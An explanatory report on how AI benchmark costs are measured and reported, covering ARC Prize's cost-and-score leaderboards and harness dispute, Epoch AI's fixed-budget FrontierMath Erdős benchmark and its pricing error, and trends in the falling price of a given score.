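Energy is sometimes used to compare AI with people, but providers rarely publish the energy use of individual requests. The human cost also depends heavily on whether it counts pay or only the brain's energy. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine of the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts this at about $12.78 per game before bonuses. If a brain uses 20 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for one game costs about 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000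 times less. ARC Prize considers energy the closer comparison with AI. But a model's list price also has to cover hardware and staff, so comparing it with the cost of a brain's electricity would make the model look far too expensive.

### Cost per run, per task and per solved task

Evaluators who report costs in dollars also have to say what each figure covers. Cost per run is the total cost of one pass through the benchmark. Cost per task is that total divided by the number of tasks attempted, and cost per solved task is the same total divided by the number solved. All three include the cost of failed attempts.

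Suppose the agent in the invented run above solves 124 of the 200 tasks. The table compares it with a cheaper agent that solves 50. The costs of both agents include retries and grading.

| Measure | First agent | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62% | 25% |
| Cost per run | $1,240 | $620 |
| Cost per task | $6.20 | $3.10 |
| Cost per solved task | $10.00 | $12.40 |

The second agent costs half as much per task but more per solved task. Cost per run is what someone would need to spend to repeat the test. Cost per task is better for comparing benchmarks of different sizes. If the evaluator makes several attempts at each task, cost per task includes all of them, so the number of attempts should appear next to it.

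Cost per solved task is useful to someone who wants work done and can easily recognize failures. It leaves out the harm from wrong answers that nobody notices. It is also unreliable when a model solves very few tasks, and undefined when it solves none. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 at medium effort cost about $87 per solved task, and o4-mini at low effort cost about $3. Both scored below 3% on 120 tasks, so one more success would have changed these figures noticeably.

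The average cost per solved task can also understate the cost of the last few successes. At o3-pro's price, the o3 preview cost about $35 per solved task in the smaller setting and $5,200 in the larger. The larger setting solved only about 12 more tasks out of 100 but cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved.

### What to publish beside a score

Interpreting a cost requires knowing the harness as well as the model's name and effort setting. At max effort, ARC Prize spent $26,098 testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness, and the model scored 62.7%. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations, the model scored 98.6% for $17,332. With the standard harness, turning reasoning off raised the cost to $49,791.

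This is a complete record for the invented run:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 1.0, all 200 tasks |
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's API, with the exact model identifier |
| Effort setting | High |
| Harness | Version 2.1, with a terminal and no web search |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt, including input; no time limit |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Score | 124 of 200 (62%), standard error 3.4 points |
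| Truncated attempts | 8, counted as failures |
| Tokens, scored attempts | 40 million stored in the cache, 460 million read from it, 12 million output (including 9 million reasoning) |
| Tokens, retries | 2 million stored, 23 million read from the cache, 0.67 million output |
| Tokens, grading | GPT-6.2 Sol: 50 million uncached input, 2 million output |
| Prices per million tokens, November 30, 2026 | Astra: $10 stored, $0.40 cached, $40 output. Sol: $2 input, $10 output. List prices, regular tier |
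| Total cost | $1,064 for scored attempts + $56 for retries + $120 for grading = $1,240 |
| Cost per task | $6.20, or $10.00 per solved task |

If all eight truncated attempts had succeeded with more tokens, the agent would have scored 66%.

The token counts let readers recalculate the cost when prices change. If OpenAI later cut Astra's output price to $20, a reader could work out that the same run would cost about $987. The original total alone would not be enough, because the reader wouldn't know how much of it was for output.

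Token counts have to be separated by type. The scored attempts used 512 million tokens, which would cost about $205 if all were cached input and $20,480 if all were output. ARC Prize gives only one total for each o3 run and multiplies it by a single price. This probably makes little difference for puzzles with short inputs and very long reasoning traces, but it could cause a large error for an agent.

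Separate token counts for each attempt are even more useful because they show whether a few very long attempts account for most of the bill. Counts for each request would also show which requests were long enough to cost more per token.

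## How ARC Prize reports score and cost together

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a person or an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little information. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of grids and has to complete another pair by the same rule. In ARC-AGI-3, the test taker has to learn simple games without instructions.

### Why cost counts

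François Chollet published the first version of the ARC benchmark in 2019, along with a new definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve new problems that nobody designed or trained it for. By this definition, a system that finds the right answer after a few tries is more intelligent than one that needs a million.

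The other reason is that developers can raise a score by spending more on each task. In 2024, the engineer Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write and refine many Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and then picked the most promising ones. This approach scored 43% on unpublished puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, while GPT-4o alone scored 5%. The company Poetiq later built a harness that repeatedly refines Gemini 3 Pro's answers. It raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much.

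ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* argues that developers should always report accuracy together with cost, and calls accuracy scores reported without cost "marketing, not science."

Dollar cost is only a rough measure of the efficiency Chollet had in mind. A price cut makes a model look more efficient even if the model works exactly as before, and the estimated cost of the o3 preview changed tenfold without any change in the model.

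### A contest with a compute limit

ARC Prize has enforced efficiency more directly in its annual contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Contestants' programs run without internet access and with limited computation. ARC Prize argues that without the limit on computation, someone with a data center could solve the original puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of simple grid operations.

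An earlier version of ARC Prize's leaderboard page gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. The Grand Prize requires a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within that budget. The best entry of 2025 cost $0.20 per task, but Chollet and colleagues report that it scored only 24%.

A year later, four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%. He received the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

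*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how another entry fitted a large model into the limits. It used an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with four L4 GPUs and twelve hours. That is 48 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $50 at $1.04 per GPU-hour or less.

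A hardware limit keeps providers' prices from affecting the result, but it excludes commercial models, because contestants can't run them on their own hardware. In 2024, ARC Prize added a leaderboard for systems that use the internet, with a cost limit of $10,000 instead of a compute limit. It offered to reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a high score, so participants had a reason to spend less than the maximum.

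### Reading the leaderboard

ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost per task. Each point for a reasoning model represents one effort setting, and a line joins the settings of the same model. The line shows how much more thinking raises the score and the cost, and it usually flattens at higher settings. Contest entries appear on the same chart, so readers can compare a small specialized system with a commercial model.

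The chart can reveal expensive models that offer no visible benefit. These are some of the results for ARC-AGI-1 that ARC Prize published in June 2025:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro, high | 59.3% | $4.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | 40.0% | $0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | 35.7% | $1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 |
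| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.0% | $0.57 |

o3-pro cost eight times as much as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 15 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with almost the same scores. The small differences in score could be chance, but the differences in cost are too large to ignore.

Costs have since fallen steeply. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the open-weight model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 at 2 cents per task. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at max. The max setting cost 4 cents per task, so testing it on 120 tasks cost about $5.

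### The testing rules

Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize calculates costs from public list prices, so readers can use its figures to budget for their own tests. ARC Prize accepts donations and free API credits from AI companies, and using list prices prevents a company from making its model look cheaper by donating credits. However, readers can't tell from list prices what ARC Prize paid or what the computation cost the provider.

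ARC Prize often tests a model at several effort settings, which shows whether extra thinking improves the score. Each setting adds the cost of another run, and testing several can take too long. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short, so the result doesn't show how the model's score changes with effort.

ARC Prize runs each setting once. This saves money but makes the scores less certain, especially on small benchmarks. A score of 60% on the 120 unpublished tasks of ARC-AGI-2 has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points as an estimate of the model's score on similar tasks. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

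The policy also limits each run on unpublished tasks to $10,000. For a benchmark of 120 tasks, that is $83 per task, or 200 times the contest budget. The cap keeps testing affordable for a small nonprofit and prevents companies from buying a place on the leaderboard with unlimited computation. But it can hide what a system can do with a larger budget. The amount of computation it allows also depends on prices, as the repricing of the o3 preview showed.

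If a model doesn't produce a full set of answers, ARC Prize counts the remaining tasks as wrong. Otherwise, a model that finished only the easier tasks could get a better score. But this rule also counts failures of the provider's API against the model. In ARC Prize's 2025 tests, its harness often timed out at higher reasoning limits. The policy now allows ARC Prize to leave out a setting it can't complete reliably, as long as it explains why.

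ARC Prize publishes the model's outputs, time taken, cost and score for each task in its public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it publishes replays of the games. Outsiders can use these records to find mistakes or recalculate costs. They can't do this for the headline scores, because those come from tasks that have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them.

By default, ARC Prize doesn't give models tools such as web search or code execution. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, so the harness does little. In ARC-AGI-3, a game can take many steps, and the harness determines what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

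### OpenAI's objection to the harness

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's engineers examined some of its attempts and concluded that the harness partly caused the low score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol's context still contained its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again at every step. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the record of earlier moves.

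OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation, and the other uses context compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about one sixth as many output tokens. With its earlier reasoning available, it spent less time thinking before each action.

This is strong evidence that the harness affected the score, although OpenAI was testing its own model and gives results only for the two settings together. The effect on total cost is less clear, because retained reasoning adds to the input on later steps and OpenAI reports the saving only for output tokens.

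The new score also doesn't show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% a few days earlier. Opus 5 was tested on ARC Prize's unpublished games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official result, so the choice of games also affects the score.

Chollet accepted part of the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses built specifically for the benchmark but accepted general API settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that letting providers use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

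OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about what the test should measure. OpenAI wants evaluators to use models as customers do, while ARC Prize wants to compare all models through the same minimal interface and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations.

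### The GPT-6 Astra results

ARC Prize published its first full comparison for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the model's score on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games and the cost of each run.

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
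| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at max effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost about $2,600 less. At every effort setting, Astra scored much higher and cost less to run in the Provider Adapter harness.

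ARC Prize also compared tokens and time, using both public and unpublished games. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. These figures leave out games that Astra solved in only one harness, so they don't explain the whole difference in cost.

The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting guards' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools,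 partly because the people in its human tests had no such tools.

When a model has two published results, people can easily compare the wrong ones. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and news outlets compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

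The 99.9% score is also the highest of six in the Provider Adapter harness, each from a single run. The other settings from low to max scored between 98.0% and 98.6%. The difference may be due to chance, and picking the best of several runs tends to overstate the score slightly.

### Why more thinking can cost less

In both harnesses in the table, the run at max effort cost less than the run with no reasoning, the opposite of what the effort setting might suggest. It cost 26% less in the Provider Adapter harness and 48% less in the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter harness, the cost fell with each increase in effort. If effort had no effect on cost, the six runs would fall in that order one time in 720. In the Standard harness, the costs in between didn't fall steadily.

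ARC Prize doesn't explain this pattern. The most likely reason is that thinking more before each action lets a model take fewer actions, so it rereads the conversation history fewer times.

Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens of cached history before each action. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens and, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), $1 per million cached input tokens.

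| Invented game | Actions | Output per action | Output cost | Input cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 100 | 2,000 tokens | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| Without reasoning | 600 | 200 tokens | $6 | $30 | $36 |

The reasoning model writes ten times as much per action and spends more on output, but its total cost is less than half the other model's. If it needed 400 actions instead of 100, it would cost $60 and lose this advantage.

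Poetiq found that its harness was probably cheaper to run on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort than at high, because the model reached correct answers sooner, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning off can raise the cost of a test.

Changing the effort setting is an unreliable way to control the cost of an agent test. When a question needs only one reply, more thinking usually costs more. In a long task, an agent that thinks more may take fewer actions, which can save more than the extra thinking costs. An evaluator who chooses low effort to save money may therefore get a worse score at a higher price. A pilot at two or three effort settings before the full run would show whether this happens.

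The Standard results also include an exception that the number of actions alone may not explain. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5%, half its score with no reasoning, and the run cost about $11,600 less. A small amount of reasoning may have made the model play worse or stop sooner, but with one run per setting, the low score could also be partly chance.

### Runs above the cap

All 12 runs cost more than $10,000, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000. Together they cost about $358,500 at list prices. Yet ARC Prize's policy still sets a $10,000 limit: "No single semi-private evaluation run can exceed this amount." "Semi-private" tasks are unpublished tasks that ARC Prize sends to commercial APIs, including the tasks it used to test Astra. The policy links to the Astra results, so ARC Prize has updated it since publishing them.

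ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception in its policy or its announcement of the results. A note on the leaderboard similarly limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize says that it may accept API credits from AI companies and that it reports list prices, so it may have paid less than the table suggests. But it doesn't give this as the reason for the exception, and the policy doesn't exempt runs that a company pays for.

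Leaving out these runs would have hidden an important result. But because ARC Prize sometimes waives its cap, readers can no longer infer from it how much computation a model on the leaderboard could have used. A developer whose expensive system ARC Prize excludes could also reasonably ask why Astra was treated differently.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 also has a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on prices. Action efficiency compares the number of actions an AI system needs to complete a level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

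At max effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after those systems learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model learns how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

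Action efficiency measures how much experience a player needs to learn the game, while cost also includes the thinking between moves. A model that thinks for an hour before each move could finish in very few actions at great expense, and another could try hundreds of moves cheaply.

The official score already takes actions into account. According to OpenAI, it measures Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares a model's performance with the human baseline. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it completed that share of the games, and dividing the cost of a run by its score wouldn't give the cost per solved game. This also helps explain why OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%, even though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game.

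### Results since September

By late November 2026, several models had almost reached the maximum score on all three benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In the same order, they have 95.8%, 93.8% and 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and 100%, 97.7% and 99.1% on ARC-AGI-3. The two-point gap between GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to only two or three tasks.

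This list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, without its cost or harness. Faisal reports scores from the Standard harness for three of the models, and the order is different:

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The listed scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from the Provider Adapter harness, and Fable 5.2's presumably does too. With their providers' memory features, the three models score within three points of each other. In the Standard harness, more than 30 points separate them, and Fable 5.2 leads.

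GPT-6.2 Astra may also be cheaper to test than its predecessor. OpenAI cut input and output prices by 20%, and Artificial Analysis reports that the price of cached input fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. If the new model used the same number of each type of token as GPT-6 Astra did in its cheapest run, the cost would fall from $17,332 to between about $6,900 and $13,900, depending on how much of the original bill was for cached input. It would be under ARC Prize's cap if that share was more than about 56%.

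## How Epoch AI uses fixed budgets and tracks the price of a score

ARC Prize lets the cost of a test vary and reports it beside the score. In one benchmark, Epoch AI instead gives every model the same dollar budget per problem, so a model can't score higher because someone spent more on it. In its research on prices, Epoch AI fixes the score and tracks the cost of reaching it.

### What the benchmark hub publishes

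Epoch AI publishes its ordinary test results on its benchmark hub, together with results from other organizations. It uses outside results partly because some benchmarks would be "prohibitively expensive" for it to run. In its own tests, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on practice problems for AIME, and eight times on MATH Level 5, an easier mathematics benchmark. The main chart shows each model's average score with an error bar of one standard error in each direction.

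The hub's documentation doesn't mention a cost per task. Readers can calculate one from the token counts in the logs, but they have to account for repeated runs. Suppose a log shows a total of 32 million output tokens for 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, and the tokens cost $40 per million. On average, each run used 2 million tokens and cost $80, or about 40 cents for each of the 198 questions. Someone who mistook the total for a single run would get $6.46 per question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used the hub's token counts this way to calculate the cost of testing dozens of models.

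### A $300 budget for unsolved problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in September 2026. The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized all of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found especially interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. Nobody had solved any of the 68 as of August 2026, so the first models tested could not have learned the solutions in training.

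In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain the fixed budget as a response to criticism from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao objected that AI companies announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail to solve, and often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. Readers need this information to calculate a success rate or the cost of a solution. A fixed list of problems and a fixed budget let them calculate both.

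Each model makes one attempt at each problem. It works without human help or internet access, but it has a terminal, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The attempt ends when a proof passes the check, or when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A tool shows the model how much of its budget remains.

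Grading costs little because a computer checks the proofs. First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, accepts proofs written in ordinary language, so it needed a pool of thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions.

But with Lean, the $300 has to cover writing a formal proof as well as finding the idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in 18 pages. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result missing from Lean's library. Even at ten tokens per line, writing that much code would cost $600 at GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens. A model could therefore find a correct proof of such a problem but fail because writing it in Lean would exceed the budget.

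A budget in dollars, unlike one in tokens, lets cheaper models use more tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about half as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so it can use about twice as many tokens for the same $300. The dollar limit also caps the bill for testing one model on all 68 problems at $20,400, as long as the harness has the right prices.

The time limit matters less. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts typically cost about $15 per hour. At that rate, $300 lasts about 20 hours.

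Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. It disproved problem 74, which is about coloring infinite graphs, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved problem 126, which is about prime factors, for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

A model that scores zero may still have some ability. One with a 3% chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about 13% of the time. The zeros also don't show which of the four models is best, although testing them cost up to $82,000 in total.

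### The cost of a solution

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000. This is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds:

$300 ÷ 0.03 = $10,000

The exact success rate, 2 ÷ 68, gives $10,200 per solution. Counting the two successful attempts at their actual cost lowers this slightly. The run then costs 66 × $300 + $218 + $247 = $20,265, nearly all of it for failed attempts, which is about $10,130 per solution.

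The estimate is fairly reliable for these 68 problems. In further attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. The estimate is much less certain for other problems of similar difficulty, because two successes in 68 attempts are consistent with a success rate from about 0.4% to 10%. That range would put the cost of a solution between about $3,000 and $84,000.

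The further attempts had larger budgets and varied harness settings, so they don't count toward the benchmark score. Including the original run, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
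| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems. The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 combined, about 2% of that total. The failed attempts included 172 at 56 other problems.

Going from two solved problems to five therefore cost about $200,000 more, or about $67,000 for each additional problem. This is only a rough guide to what a larger budget buys, because some of the money went to solving problems 74 and 126 again, and Epoch AI didn't try every problem the same number of times. A proper test would give every problem the same larger budget and record how much had been spent when the model found each solution.

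### The metering error

OpenAI hadn't published a price for GPT-6 Astra when Epoch AI tested it, so the harness calculated the model's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had used $545 to $572 worth of tokens.

ARC Prize had also borrowed another model's price for the o3 preview, but that affected only the cost it reported. Here the borrowed price affected the test itself, because the harness stopped the test based on that price.

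To correct the results, Adamczewski and Bloom used the token counts to recalculate the cost of every attempt at Astra's actual prices. The new costs were 1.8 to 2.0 times the original figures, depending on the mix of tokens. They then counted a problem as solved only if the solution had cost at most $300. They left the failures unchanged, reasoning that an attempt that failed with more money would also have failed with less.

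The correction changed one result. Astra had disproved problem 1, a 1931 conjecture about sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. This solution cost $405, so it no longer counted, and Astra's score fell from three problems to two.

The correction can't undo the effect of the wrong budget display. When Astra had spent $300 at its actual prices, the tool showed only about $160 spent and $140 left, so the model planned for a budget of about $560. With the correct figure, it might have tried fewer approaches or started writing the Lean proof sooner. It might then have solved problem 1 within the budget, or failed on a problem that it did solve. This uncertainty would not exist if the harness had not shown the model a budget.

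Adamczewski and Bloom considered the result good enough to keep, since the alternative was to discard the run. The results on the two solved problems are probably reliable, because Astra also solved them in every later attempt. It is less clear whether Astra could have solved problem 1 with $300 and an accurate display.

The error also affects the run's cost. The figure of roughly $20,000 appears to count each attempt only up to the $300 limit, but at Astra's actual prices, the 65 attempts that the harness stopped used about $35,000 to $37,000 worth of tokens. Anyone repeating the run with the same mistake would need to budget for that amount.

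Epoch AI now applies the same correction whenever it tests a model before its price is public, according to its web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### Solutions since September

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's page lists official benchmark runs, its other attempts and outside solutions separately. Many of the outside solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October.

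These solutions don't change any model's benchmark score. OpenAI's model solved the problems without Epoch AI's $300 limit, so the solutions don't show what a model can do for that amount. But they are evidence that AI could solve more of the problems than the score of 3% might suggest.

The published solutions will eventually make the benchmark harder to use, because new models may learn them in training. This was not yet a problem as of late October, because no model Epoch AI had tested had a training cutoff later than June 2026. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before the model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If it left out all 17, only 51 problems would remain, and GPT-6 Astra would score zero on them because both problems it solved in the benchmark run would be gone.

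### The falling price of a fixed score

Epoch AI also tracks how quickly the price of a given score falls. Its first major estimate was *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). For each of six benchmarks, Epoch AI took an older model's score and recorded the price per million tokens of each new, cheaper model that matched or beat that score.

GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. Epoch AI fitted a trend to these two prices and four in between, and found that the price of matching GPT-4's score had fallen 40-fold per year.

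The price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The highest figure appears to come from GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, for which the data cover only seven months. In that time, the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 63-fold. The 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted trend to a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

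The 2025 estimate used the price per token, which leaves out how much each model writes. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate based on the cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different times over the previous three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, which leaves about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall.

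Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model reached it for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less. The cost of running all 198 questions fell from about $59 to 8 cents. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give, January 31, is that of the smaller o3-mini.

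The price in this example fell much faster than average, since a 13-fold yearly fall would reduce it only about 47-fold in 18 months. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold per year, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold per year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

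Gundlach and colleagues, a group at MIT, found a somewhat slower fall. They combined the token counts from Epoch AI's hub with archived prices from Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider for each model. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of a run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). It gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The number c is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost at a fixed score. For GPQA Diamond, a 5.3-fold yearly fall corresponds to a c of about −1.67.

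The table gives the results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. SWE-bench Verified is a software engineering benchmark.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall at the same score | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

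Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold drop per year. The result for SWE-bench Verified is too uncertain to show a drop, because it doesn't rule out a value below 1, which would mean that costs rose. Including every model lowered the estimates to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

They give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. They measured the cost of a whole run, so longer reasoning traces raise a model's cost. They left out the period before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

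Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found an even slower fall of about 2-fold per year during 2025 and 2026. The study used an index of posted token prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for model quality. Roodman and Bye looked only for the cheapest way to reach each score, so it makes sense that they found a faster fall.

Zhu also shows that such estimates depend on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks that models may have seen in training hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the yearly rate by a factor of about 1.6.

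### Why benchmark runs haven't become cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the average cost of a full benchmark run stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified and rose on GPQA Diamond. The cost of a run for the model with the best score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold per year. That range is a rough estimate, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting data points.

Artificial Analysis's bills have risen too, but its benchmarks changed over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues compared runs of the same benchmarks, so harder tasks can't explain their result. They attribute it to larger models and longer reasoning traces.

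The two trends are compatible because they follow different models. In this invented example, the cost of reaching any given score falls tenfold per year, while the best model improves every year:

| Score | Cost of a run in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **$100** | $10 | $1 |
| 80% | Not yet possible | **$300** | $30 |
| 90% | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | **$900** |

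The bold figures are for each year's best model. Someone who only needs a score of 60% pays $100 in the first year and $1 in the third. An evaluator who always tests the best model pays $100, then $300, then $900.

The best model can cost more to run even while tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model needs 100 times as many tokens to reach a higher score, the run costs ten times as much. Zhu found that the price of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price per token.

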